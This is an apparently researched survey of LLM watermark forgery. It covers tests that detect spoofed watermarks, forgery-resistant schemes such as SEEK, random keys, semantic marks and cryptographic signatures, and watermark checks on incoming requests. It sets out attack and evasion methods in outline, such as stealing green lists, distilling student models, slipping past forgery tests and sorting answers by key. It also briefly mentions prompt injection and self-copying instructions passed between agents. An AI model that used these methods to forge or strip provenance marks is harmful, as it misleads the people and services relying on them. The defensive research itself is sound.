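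A false positive occurs when the test calls a genuine text forged. When Gloaguen and colleagues set the target false positive rate to 1%, the test wrongly called between 0% and 1% of genuine texts forged in the main experiments. With a target of 5%, the rate was between 3% and 7%. The rate also stayed near or below the target when they mixed human writing into genuine texts, up to 20% of the total, and when they paraphrased genuine texts with DIPPER. An honest user who edits a model's answer is therefore unlikely to be falsely accused of forgery.

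These results depend on generating a new text for each comparison. The researchers tried to avoid this step by estimating the expected correlation once, from 512,000 tokens of genuine text. The test then flagged too many genuine texts as forged, because the expected correlation varies from text to text.

The experiments are too small to establish very low error rates. Each combination of settings had only about 330 samples of the longest length, 3,000 tokens, which is too few to verify a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The experiments also used news articles and general instructions, so they do not show how Reprompting performs when the watermarked model refuses to continue the opening of a harmful forgery.

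### How much text the test needs

The main experiments watermarked Llama 2 7B with a green-list scheme that hashes the sum of the preceding tokens. One forger used the counting attack by Jovanović and colleagues with 30,000 answers, and the other was a small Pythia model trained on 640,000 watermarked passages. The table shows the share of forgeries that the test identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

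| Forger and test | h | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Reprompting | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting, Reprompting | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Counting, Reprompting | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Counting, Standard | 3 | 27% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Trained model, Reprompting | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained model, Reprompting | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

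The test works on both the forger that counts tokens and the one that trains a model. Reprompting was stronger than Standard despite its extra noise, probably because its frequency measure is closer to what the forger has learned. Rows with different values of h are not directly comparable, because the watermark was stronger at h = 3 (δ = 4) than at the other values (δ = 2). The trained forger is missing at h = 3 because it could not forge that watermark reliably.

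All the figures come from pooled texts, which the researchers made by joining passages of 50 to 400 tokens to reach the lengths in the table. Pooling did not distort the statistic, but it requires the provider to know that the texts have a common source, such as one website or account. If half of the pooled text is genuine, the difference in correlation is roughly halved, and the test needs about four times as many tokens to reach the same result. A failure to find forgery in a single short text is weak evidence that the watermark is genuine, because the test missed 84% of the counting attacker's forgeries with 500 tokens and h = 2.

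The forger can't easily remove the trace by collecting more answers. In an experiment with h = 1 and 1,000 tokens, a ninefold increase in training data lowered the detection rate only from 94% to 87%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using the provider's own model to write the forgeries didn't help much either, which suggests that the test detects gaps in the forger's knowledge rather than differences in style between models.

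### Other watermarks, including SynthID-Text

The method extends to watermarks without green lists if the tester replaces the colour with the number that the detector computes for each token. On SelfHash, Reprompting identified 70% to 83% of the counting attacker's forgeries at 1,000 tokens and at least 99% at 2,000. On Aaronson's scheme, it identified about 90% of a trained model's forgeries at 500 tokens, but it also wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine texts when set to allow 1%. The test was weaker on the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a fixed sequence of random numbers. It identified 65% of forgeries when the sequence could start at 4 different positions and 30% when it could start at 256.

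In their study of SynthID-Text, Jovanović and colleagues applied the test to 2,000 forgery attempts made with the counting attack. The actual false positive rate matched the chosen one, and the detection rate was high given enough text, much as it was for the older schemes. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens, so a pool of 2,000 tokens would take four or five of them. They left open whether the test would also work on SynthID-Text forgeries made by a trained model.

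### Forgeries that leave no such trace

The test can't expose a piggyback edit, because the marked model chose nearly all of the words with the key. If someone changes "faster" to "slower" in a genuine answer, the rest of the text keeps its correlation. Text that the marked model has translated or rewritten passes for the same reason. The experiments with human edits and paraphrases also treat edited model text as genuine text that the test should accept. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that the boundary between a forgery and an edited answer is unclear in such cases, since mixing human and model writing is a normal use of a chatbot.

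An attacker who consults the detector or the marked model at every step may also escape this test. They can look up colours in rare sequences as well as common ones, so the gap in knowledge that the test relies on should be much smaller. DE-MARK works this way, and nearly all of its forgeries got past the detector in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also left out Unigram, because an attacker can recover its single green list completely and then has no unfamiliar contexts.

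*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a different test, for forgers who steer their text with a public detector. The provider marks its text with two keys, choosing one at random for each token, and builds the public detector on only one of them. To test a suspect text, it subtracts each token's private-key score from its public-key score and adds up the differences. In genuine text each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore flip the signs at random R times and compute

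p = (1 + number of random totals at least as large as the real one) / (1 + R).

A forger who follows the public detector raises the public score but leaves the private one unchanged, so the real total is unusually large and p is small. The test needs neither a reference collection nor new text from the model, and was tested on single texts of about 220 tokens. However, it misses forgers who learn from the model's answers, because those answers contain the patterns of both keys. Such attackers forged most texts at h = 2 without creating an imbalance, but at most 3% at h = 3.

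### Attempts to avoid the tests

The two-key study also tested a forger who deliberately tried to evade detection. The forger could see the public score of every token and replaced up to 20% of the words in human-written answers, trying to raise the public score enough to pass the provider's full detector without making the imbalance obvious. In the most successful version, 70% of the texts passed the full detector and the forgery test flagged 36% of those, so about 45% of all the texts got past both checks. When the forger pushed the score higher, 85% passed the detector, but the forgery test flagged two-thirds of those, leaving 29% that got past both.

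Apparently no one has measured how well forgeries evade the test based on common and rare sequences, despite claims of stealth. An and colleagues call DITTO "highly evasive" because stronger forgeries did not consistently have higher perplexity, but this test does not measure perplexity. DITTO also gives more weight to preferences it has learned from common sequences, which should make the trace stronger.

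Adaptive Stealing, the attack in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, fills gaps in the forger's data by pooling rare contexts with common ones that share some of their tokens. This helps when the watermark ignores the tokens that differ. But a provider knows which tokens its watermark uses and can measure context frequency using only those, so pooling over the others would not hide the remaining gaps. The study evaluates its forgeries by their detector scores.

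Huang and colleagues cite the forgery tests in their RLSpoofer paper, but evaluate their attack by detector success, similarity in meaning and text quality. RLSpoofer trains on only 100 pairs, which contain far fewer word sequences than the forgers in the table had, and this would normally leave larger gaps. The result for the PF watermark is harder to predict because the attack may exploit a weakness in the detector instead of learning the rule.

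Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who learns the green lists adaptively might avoid leaving the trace, and they leave such an attack to future work. A forger might also deliberately use fewer green tokens in common sequences. If the forged passage in the first example had 80 green tokens in each half, its correlation would be zero and its z-score would still be about 6.9, well above the usual thresholds. To pass Reprompting, the forger would also have to imitate the slightly negative correlation of genuine text. No published study appears to have tried either approach against this test.

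## Watermarks designed to resist forgery

Tests for forgery help only after someone has published a forged text. Several research groups have therefore tried to make the watermark itself harder to forge. Their designs block different attacks, and most have drawbacks, such as reduced robustness to editing or an inability to mark short texts.

### Giving each green list several supports

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off between resistance to stealing and resistance to removal. They kept a long context but let several tokens support the same list, so an editor has to replace all of those tokens.

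They started from the "minimum" method, in which the context token with the smallest hash decides the list. Tokens normally have so many possible hash values that ties are rare. When the researchers allowed only 16 values, two or more context tokens often shared the smallest one. More marked texts then stayed detectable after ChatGPT rewrote them, at the same false positive rate of 1%:

| Tokens in the context | Ordinary hash | Only 16 hash values |
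|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 80.3% |
| 8 | 49.5% | 78.9% |
| 16 | 43.1% | 72.9% |
| 32 | 32.4% | 53.4% |

The gain comes with less variety, because 16 hash values allow only 16 green lists, and some are much more common than others. In a context of 16 tokens, the lowest value occurs with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or 64%, so almost two-thirds of positions use the same list. The text becomes more repetitive, and the watermark starts to resemble Unigram.

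The researchers' final scheme, SEEK, restores the variety by building each green list from parts:

1. Hash each of the last h tokens to a number from 1 to d.
2. Split the vocabulary into d groups.
3. For group i, use one partial green list if the number i occurs among the hashes, and a default partial list if it doesn't.
4. Join the partial lists into one green list and boost its tokens as usual.

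Suppose "overcast" belongs to group 3. Its colour is the same whether one or four of the preceding tokens hash to 3, and an editor can change the other tokens without affecting that colour. Each group has two possible partial lists, so the scheme can produce up to 2^d different green lists.

Shen and colleagues compared SEEK (h = d = 6) with the ordinary minimum method. The attackers had 30,000 watermarked answers. The ranges cover several sets of prompts, and the detector's false positive rate was 0.1% for the counting attack and 1% in the other two columns.

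| Scheme | Counting forgeries accepted | Student model's forgeries accepted | Detected after ChatGPT's rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum method, window of 4 | 85–95% | 24–66% | 59–74% |
| Minimum method, window of 6 | 10–31% | 14–24% | 50–60% |
| SEEK, window of 6 | 7–18% | 9–16% | 69–86% |

Most of the protection against forgery comes from the longer window, which the ordinary method can also use. SEEK's main contribution is allowing a longer window without making the watermark easier to remove.

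These results may overstate how hard SEEK is to steal. Each word's colour depends only on whether its group's number is present in the context, and with these settings the number is present about two-thirds of the time. A thief could learn much of the rule by counting words without regard to context, then look for the context words that change a word's colour. The attacks in the comparison were designed for other schemes and did not exploit this structure.

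### Choosing a key at random for each answer

A provider can also confuse thieves by switching between keys, but this achieves little if the detector accepts a match with any of them. When Jovanović and colleagues tried it with four keys, their attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, propose a stricter rule. The provider picks one of r keys at random for each answer, and the detector tests a suspect text against all of them:

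- If no key matches, the text did not come from the provider.
- If exactly one key matches, the text is genuine.
- If two or more keys match, the text is probably forged.

When several keys are in use, each genuine answer carries the pattern of only one. An attacker who can't tell which key marked which answer learns a blend of all the patterns, so a forgery strong enough to match one key will often match others.

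Each additional key gives an ordinary text another chance to match by accident. If every test has a false positive rate of α and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − α)^r.

With α = 1%, this is about 3.9% for four keys and 7.7% for eight. To keep the total at 1% with four keys, the provider has to lower the rate for each key to about 0.25%, which raises the z-score threshold from 2.33 to 2.81. Some genuine texts then score below the threshold. With four keys, the detector failed to accept 3% of genuine answers, compared with none with one key.

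The problem becomes severe if every customer has a separate key. With 1,000 keys and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, an unwatermarked text has a 63% chance of matching at least one key. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a bound on false matches that rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text. It proposes using some tokens only to show that a text is watermarked, and the rest to identify the user. Replacing keys from time to time causes the same problem, because the detector still has to test the old keys on older texts.

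Aremu and colleagues measured the benefit using the counting attack on SelfHash. They considered a forgery successful only if the text was harmful and the detector accepted it.

| Number of keys | Detector accepts any match | Detector requires exactly one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

Student models did even worse. With four keys, their success rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful prompts and from 74% to 1% on another. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a student trained on text watermarked with two keys learns each watermark weakly.

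The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. If a forgery matches each key independently with probability p, it matches exactly one with probability

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1).

This is highest when p = 1/r, where it equals (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). The maximum is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below 37% however many keys the provider adds. The bound holds no matter how many answers the forger collects, but a forger who knows the design could practise with keys of their own until their texts typically match just one. At 42% per attempt, the chance that at least one of three independent forgeries passes is 81%. Aremu and colleagues reply that the forger can't see which attempts fail, and that any text matching several keys may expose the whole campaign.

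Even this guarantee disappears if the attacker can sort the answers by key. In experiments, an attacker with 5,000 labelled answers for each of four keys trained a small classifier that identified the key 92% of the time, and 65% of the resulting forgeries succeeded. Attackers without labels grouped similar answers instead. With the same number of answers, they succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. Against SelfHash, success fell to 1% or less if the attacker did not know the watermark's settings, but a provider that follows Kerckhoffs' principle has to assume that the attacker knows them.

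Honest users can also trigger the forgery verdict. With four possible keys, two answers combined in one document will have different keys 75% of the time. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that a match with several keys lead to a review rather than an automatic accusation.

Using several keys does not hide the presence of a watermark either. The test in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* still detected green-list watermarks on three models when the provider drew the key at random from a pool.

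### Opening the detector to the public

These defences assume a private detector, so teachers and journalists depend on the provider to check a text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* measured how much a public detector would help a forger who has not stolen the watermarking rule. The forger started from human-written answers and either changed 10% of the words or had a small model rephrase the text. The table shows the better result of the two methods at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

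| What the detector returns | Green-list forgeries accepted | Forgeries of Aaronson's scheme accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no public detector) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| A score for every token | 79% | 56% |

A detector that returns a p-value for the whole text is nearly as dangerous as one that scores every token. Yes-or-no answers barely helped this forger, but they do help someone who already has a stolen watermarking rule.

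To resist forgery, the study proposes using the same two keys as its forgery test, one public and one private. Meta's TextSeal already assigns each token to one of two keys, and the researchers also built two-key versions of green-list watermarks and SynthID-Text.

This protection makes the public test weaker. If only half the tokens carry the public key's mark, the expected z-score is half as high, and the public detector needs about four times as much text to reach the same score.

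### Tying the mark to the meaning

Hiding the pattern doesn't prevent piggyback edits. To stop them, a watermark has to survive a faithful paraphrase but break when the meaning changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a profile of an award winner. An attacker changed "problem-solver" to "troublemaker" and made similar edits elsewhere, but the share of green words fell only from 95% to 85%.

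Their scheme derives the green list from what the text means. It works on a finished draft:

1. A small model, the mapping model, reads the whole draft and assigns every token in the vocabulary a positive or negative number. Tokens with positive numbers are green.
2. A language model paraphrases the draft and favours the green tokens.
3. To check a text later, the detector runs the mapping model on that text and counts the green tokens.

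The detector never sees the draft, so it depends on the mapping model giving similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues trained the model on sets of three texts: an original x, a faithful paraphrase x⁺, and a version x⁻ with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. The training minimises

max(0, sim(f(x), f(x⁻)) − sim(f(x), f(x⁺)) + m),

where f(x) is the model's list of numbers for x, sim is cosine similarity, and m is a margin. The result is zero once the paraphrase's list resembles the original's more closely than the distorted version's does, by at least m.

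The mapping model has to read the whole draft because a change near the end can reverse the meaning of everything before it. When Liu and colleagues based the lists only on the preceding text, attackers who altered just the second half of a passage succeeded much more often.

In October 2025 the same group published a version trained by reinforcement learning. An and colleagues let the mapping model propose a green list, generated a marked text with it, attacked the text and rewarded the model according to the outcome. If D is the detection score, the reward is

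R = D(marked) + D(paraphrased) − D(sentiment reversed) − D(hate inserted) − Σ |D(u) − 0.5|.

The last sum covers the unmarked text and its three altered versions. Without it, the mapping model could get a high reward simply by giving hate speech a low score, whether or not the text had ever been watermarked.

The table compares the two schemes with a basic green list on news-like texts from Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are AUCs against unmarked text. The first two should be high and the last two low.

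| Scheme | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic green list | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Contrastive training | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both schemes, the mark breaks when the meaning changes in these ways, and in the second it also survives paraphrasing well. But the 0.01 may partly reflect a tendency to give all hate speech a low score, which the last term in the reward reduced but did not eliminate. The tests also used the same kinds of attack as the training, so they don't show that the mark would break if someone changed one number in a dosage instruction, a change that barely alters the text's general meaning.

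In practice, the provider has to generate a complete draft and then paraphrase it, so the user waits longer for the first word. The reinforcement-learning version also needs a new mapping model for every language model. Both papers report AUCs but not the share of marked texts a detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which could be low even with an AUC of 0.97.

These schemes may also be somewhat harder to steal. Liu and colleagues marked one text 5,000 times and found that 53% to 66% of the most frequent words were green, compared with 80% to 82% for the basic scheme. An and colleagues say they have not tested attacks that learn the rule.

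Another option is to add a fragile mark alongside a robust one. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* notes that Feng and colleagues do this by giving two marks contexts of different lengths. If someone replaces 5% of the tokens at random, about 90% of positions stay intact for a mark with context length h = 1, but only 63% for one with h = 8. A large gap between the two marks' scores therefore suggests editing, but it does not show whether the edits were malicious. Small edits can also go unnoticed, because changing one word in a 400-token text disturbs at most nine positions even for the fragile mark.

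### What "unforgeable" means

The defences described so far make known attacks less successful, but a better attack could defeat them. Cryptographers try to prove that no efficient attack exists, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

The basic tool of these watermarks is the digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a short string, the signature, from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The scheme is unforgeable if an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of signing a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Here, "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ as λ grows, where λ is the security parameter that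 sets the length of the keys.

Aremu and colleagues give the most direct translation to watermarks. For every efficient attacker who produces a text x,

Pr[the detector accepts x and x is not in Q] ≤ negl(λ),

where Q is the set of answers that the attacker received from the marked model. Their own method does not meet this standard, as they acknowledge. Nor can any watermark that survives editing, because a genuine answer with one altered word is no longer in Q. Cryptographic watermarks therefore have to define how much of a genuine answer a text may change before it counts as a forgery.

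Some authors use "unforgeable" more loosely. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses it to mean that people who have the detector will find it difficult to work out how the provider generates the watermark. The scheme uses separate neural networks for generation and detection. This does not prove that it is secure against a forger who tries one word after another and keeps whatever raises the detector's score, because that forger does not need to know how the watermark is generated.

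### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a real digital signature in the model's choice of words:

1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
2. The system signs a hash of the passage and adds error-correcting bits. It then combines the result with a second hash of the passage, so that the bits look random.
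3. For each bit, the model writes a short block of tokens. A public hash function turns the block into 0 or 1. If the result is wrong, the model writes the block again.

About half of all possible blocks give the right bit, so the model needs two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back and check the signature, without asking the provider or showing it the text.

The signature requires a long text. If it has 400 bits after error correction and each block of 8 tokens carries one bit, the text must continue for 3,200 tokens after the opening passage. A green-list detector can often detect its watermark in 200 tokens. Shorter blocks would reduce the length, but each block must leave the model enough choice of words to produce either bit. When the model recites a poem, every attempt at a block gives the same words and perhaps the same wrong bit. Error correction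 can repair only a limited number of such failures.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker can't produce a text the detector accepts unless the text shares a minimum number of consecutive tokens with a genuine answer. The proof assumes that the attacker has the public key and as many marked answers as they want. The result therefore covers attackers who count words in marked answers, train a student model on them, or use the detector as a guide.

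The proof does not rule out copying a signed run of text and surrounding it with other material. The signature also covers only the opening passage. Because the hash function is public, a forger can keep that passage and write new text after it, choosing blocks that hash to the copied signature bits.

The main drawback is reduced robustness to editing. The watermark is guaranteed to survive only if a long enough run of tokens stays unchanged. Changing one word in the opening passage invalidates that passage's signature, and an ordinary paraphrase removes the watermark.

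### Codes that look like chance

Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes tolerate more editing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes them as error-correcting codes whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the decoding key. The provider substitutes a codeword for the random numbers normally used to choose between possible words.

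In a simplified case, the model writes single bits. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the system can always write the bit from the codeword. When 1 has a probability of 90%, the system can match the codeword only 60% of the time without changing the model's average probabilities. The finished text is therefore a copy of the codeword with errors. The detector can correct these errors if the model's output was uncertain enough, and it can also correct some errors introduced by later edits.

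Such a watermark can be undetectable in the strict sense that no efficient observer without the keys can distinguish marked answers from unmarked ones, however many they collect. Counting word frequencies then reveals nothing, because the proof rules out any difference that an efficient test could find.

A forger might still fake an undetectable watermark by combining pieces of genuine answers, without understanding the pattern in them. Lin and colleagues explain that even the strongest codes of this type, which reject anything far from a codeword, can't guarantee that ordinary text is safe from forgery. The text is only a damaged copy of a codeword, so a passage may differ greatly from every genuine answer and still be close to a codeword.

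### Signatures that survive small edits

Lin and colleagues combine both ideas in a scheme published in February 2026. Their definition allows for editing, so the detector should accept a text that is close to an answer the attacker received. An efficient attacker should have only a negligible chance of getting any other text accepted.

They achieve this with a robust signature, which remains valid when the signed text changes slightly. For a block of text y it consists of two parts,

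σ = (h(y), τ),

where h is a special hash function and τ is an ordinary digital signature on h(y). Given the hashes of two blocks, anyone can tell whether the blocks differ in only a small share of their bits. The detector accepts an edited block if τ is valid and the block's hash shows that it is close to y. The model hides each block's robust signature in the next block, for example with a pseudorandom code, so the text forms a chain.

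The scheme can also recover the original wording, because the detector can use the hash to find which bits have changed and restore the signed block. If someone changes a dose in a genuine answer from 5 to 9 milligrams, the detector still accepts the text, but it also shows that the model wrote 5. The journalist asking about a dangerous dose would then have an answer, which an ordinary watermark can't provide.

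The proof does not cover the contents of the last block in a chain, which carries a signature for the block before it but has none of its own. "Close" covers only substitutions. An inserted or deleted word shifts everything after it and can spoil the block it occurs in. The version with a secret detection key tolerates changes to a fixed share of each block, but in the version that anyone can check, that share shrinks as the blocks get longer.

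The paper proves its results mathematically and reports no tests on a language model, so it is unclear how long a text would have to be in practice. In October 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* concluded that no cryptographic scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

### Which attacks each design blocks

The percentages in this table are the share of forgeries that succeeded in the tests described above. The tests used different detectors and quality requirements, so the percentages show the rough size of the remaining risk but can't be used to rank the designs.

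| Design | Learning the rule | Training a student | Piggyback edits | Querying the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 7–18% | 9–16% | no protection | needs a private detector |
| Four random keys | about 20%, up to 62% if the thief sorts answers by key | 1–6% | no protection | needs a private detector |
| Public and private key | at most 3% with h = 3 | not tested | no protection | partial protection |
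| Mark tied to meaning | small test only | not tested | breaks the mark after the changes tested | not tested |
| Signature on exact text | proved secure | proved secure | breaks the mark if the edit is in the signed passage | proved secure |
| Robust signature | proved secure | proved secure | accepts small edits but can restore the original | proved secure |

A provider could combine some of these designs. Aremu and colleagues suggest combining their random keys with a check for local edits, since each defends against an attack that the other misses. But two marks in one text share a limited number of free word choices, so each becomes weaker or needs a longer text.

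None of the designs stops someone from asking the marked model to translate or rewrite a text.

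## Using watermarks to tell whether a model wrote a request

Research on text watermarks mostly concerns the text models produce, but an AI service could also check the requests it receives for watermarks. A request is independent if a person wrote it without a model's help, and relayed if a model wrote it and a person or program passed it on. A relayed request may still carry the model's watermark.

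### Why a service might want to know

One reason to check whether a model wrote a request is to notice when a model's output steers its own later use. Coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software, often start by reading a project's instruction file. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At least 17.7% of these projects' instruction sets first appeared in a change that carried a coding agent's signature, so models help to write the instructions that later models follow. People may correct these texts, since 81.8% of the sets later changed, but many of those changes also carried an agent's signature. The signatures don't show which sentences the agent wrote. A watermark might help, because the median instruction set has 818 words, which may be enough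 text to detect one.

A service might also want to trace copied instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a user can paste an attacker's instructions from a website without noticing. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. If many requests contain the same watermarked passage, they may have a common source. But a watermark test can't detect instructions that an attacker wrote by hand.

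The third purpose is to count human decisions. Companies use searches, votes and clicks as evidence of what people want, which misleads them if programs produce many of these. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied 370,737 posts on Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent. They trained a model to predict which posts would get upvotes. When they replaced half of the more credible agents in the training data with agents that had weak signs of credibility, such as a low reputation or no verified email address, the model's AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. The experiment compared two groups of agents, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a service loses when agents replace people.

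Existing proposals for checking the origin of inputs rely on labels. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a web standard under which each page would declare where its content came from and how much human oversight it had. *Prompt Infection* proposes a tag on every message that comes from another agent instead of a user. No published study appears to have used a watermark to sort incoming requests. The error rates below are therefore calculated from detection rates measured on ordinary text and assumed numbers of requests and attackers.

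### Four kinds of request

| Request | Expected result | Conclusion the service draws |
|---|---|---|
| A person's text without a mark | not flagged | independent (correct) |
| A model's text with its mark | flagged | relayed (correct) |
| A person's text with a forged mark | flagged | relayed (wrong) |
| A model's text with its mark removed | not flagged | independent (wrong) |

A forged watermark can help someone make a service discount what other people say. Suppose a city uses an AI system to sort comments on a building plan and sets aside those that a model seems to have written. An opponent could offer residents a human-written template that carries a forged watermark. The city would then set aside the comments of residents who used it and misjudge local opinion. A forger may also want to blame a model for a request they wrote themselves. And if a service trusts its own model's text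 more than a stranger's, a forged watermark could help an attacker get the service to follow their instructions.

Removing a watermark helps someone who wants a program to pass for many people. The operator of a thousand automated accounts might want them to count as a thousand customers, or to avoid limits that apply only to agents. This also harms other users, because the service adapts to demand that doesn't exist. A provider looking for feedback loops would also underestimate how much of its model's input the model itself had generated earlier.

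The harm from an error depends on what the service does with the result. A wrong flag harms no particular person if the service only counts flagged requests in a monthly statistic, but if it refuses those requests, each wrong flag turns away someone who may have no way to contest the refusal.

### How often a flag would be right

Let π be the share of requests that are relayed, d the share of relayed requests that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

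πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests of 400 tokens each, and 10% of them are relayed. OpenAI reports that textGrain, at a false positive rate of 1%, has a detection rate of 92% for unedited text and 17% after synonyms replace a quarter of the words.

| Assumption | Relayed requests flagged | Independent requests flagged | Flags that are right | Relayed requests that pass |
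|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 8,000 |
| Senders edit all relayed text | 17,000 | 9,000 | 65% | 83,000 |
| 5% of independent requests carry forgeries, of which 80% succeed | 92,000 | 44,550 | 67% | 8,000 |
| Both attacks | 17,000 | 44,550 | 28% | 83,000 |

In the forgery row, 45,000 independent requests carry a forged watermark, and the detector wrongly flags 36,000 of them. It also flags 8,550 of the remaining 855,000 independent requests by chance.

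The shares of requests under attack are assumptions that nobody has measured. Senders probably wouldn't all edit their text. The 80% success rate comes from attacks on older green-list schemes, whereas the counting attack on SynthID-Text succeeded at most 15% of the time. At a 15% success rate, 86% of the flags would be right. A forger can also do harm with fewer than 5% of all requests. If the forger's template reaches 1,000 residents and 80% of the forgeries succeed, the detector flags about 800 of their comments instead of the ten expected by chance, while the service's overall accuracy hardly changes.

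When senders edit the text they relay, the service learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag. With no attack, fewer than 1% of unflagged requests are relayed. If senders edit all relayed text, that share rises to 8.5%, only slightly below the 10% among all requests.

The base rate of relayed requests matters as much as the attacks do. If only 1% of requests were relayed, the detector would flag 9,200 relayed requests and 9,900 independent ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong even without an attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* reports that OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2024, noting that even a low false positive rate produces many mistakes when a detector checks large volumes of text.

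A stricter threshold reduces accidental flags. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce detection from 92% to about 74%. With 10% of requests relayed and no attack, about 99% of flags would be right. But if forgers aimed for higher scores and still succeeded 80% of the time, only 67% of flags would be right, the same as before.

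A service that only wants to know how common relayed requests are can correct for ordinary errors. If q is the share of all requests that the detector flags, the estimate is

π = (q − f) / (d − f).

With no attack, q is 10.1% and the formula correctly estimates 10%. If senders edit all relayed text but the service still assumes 92% detection, the estimate falls to 1.8%. With the forgeries in the table, it rises to 13.9%. Averaging over a million requests removes chance variation but not an error that attackers cause in the same direction every time.

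### What goes wrong without an attacker

Requests are often much shorter than 400 tokens. If textGrain's average score grows with the square root of the length, as a green-list watermark's does, its detection rate would fall from about 80% at 200 tokens to around 23% at 50. At that rate, about 77,000 of the 100,000 relayed requests would go undetected even if nobody edited them. The EU's code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens from its watermarking requirement, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, so a provider that follows the code may leave short texts unmarked.

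Longer requests have a different problem, because much of their text may be quoted. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer and adds "Is this right?" has made an independent request, although nearly every token in it came from a model. A fair test would use only the person's own words, and this example has too few of them.

A model without a watermark can also repeat the watermark pattern of a model it talks to, as Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) found in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*. They tested the unmarked model's replies at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. When two 13-billion-parameter Guanco models talked and one used a green-list watermark, the detector flagged 11.2% of the unmarked model's texts, each made of five replies joined together. It flagged 0.4% when neither model was watermarked. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, repeated the pattern far less,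 with at most 2.5% of its texts flagged in any setting.

Khachaturov and colleagues propose that the detector ignore word sequences that appeared in the input, which removed the copied watermark in their tests. A chatbot provider could do the same with follow-up requests, since it has the earlier conversation, but it couldn't recognise text quoted from a conversation held elsewhere.

The researchers also found that in long conversations with chatbots, people's messages gradually scored as more like machine text on Binoculars, a detector that doesn't use watermarks. People may have adopted the chatbot's style or pasted in more of its text, but the result doesn't show that they pick up a watermark.

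Each key can identify only one provider's text. Anthropic says its key can't show whether another company's AI wrote something, even if that AI has its own watermark. If the service's own model wrote 30% of the relayed requests in the example, its detector would catch 27,600 and miss 72,400. More detectors add false positives, just as more keys do. Five detectors would together flag about 4.9% of independent requests, so even if they covered every relayed request, only about two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

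*ByteMark* (2026) proposes a single watermark that a detector could recognise in text from any participating model. Providers split text into tokens differently, so a shared method isn't enough by itself. The European Commission study suggests a central verifier that would pass a text to each participating provider's detector. That might suit a published article, but a service that checked private requests this way would send its users' text to several other companies.

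No detector can find a watermark in text from a model that doesn't add one, and many open-weight models don't. Programs normally call a model through an API, where textGrain is off by default, so automated requests may be among the least likely to carry OpenAI's mark.

### When a person uses a model to write

When a person has a model translate or polish their own request, the text can carry a genuine watermark even though the person came up with the request. This could cause more wrong conclusions than forgery. Suppose that 10% of the 900,000 people who wrote their own requests have a watermarked model translate them, and that the detector recognises 92% of the translations. It would flag 82,800 of them, plus 8,100 unwatermarked requests by chance. Only half of all flagged requests would then have originated with a model. The errors would mainly affect people writing in a second language,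 a group that OpenAI worried about in 2024 for the same reason.

The watermark also can't show who made a decision. A person may ask a chatbot what to do and then type the request in their own words. Someone else may dictate every detail of a request to an agent that writes it out. A service that used even a perfect detector to count human decisions would get both cases wrong.

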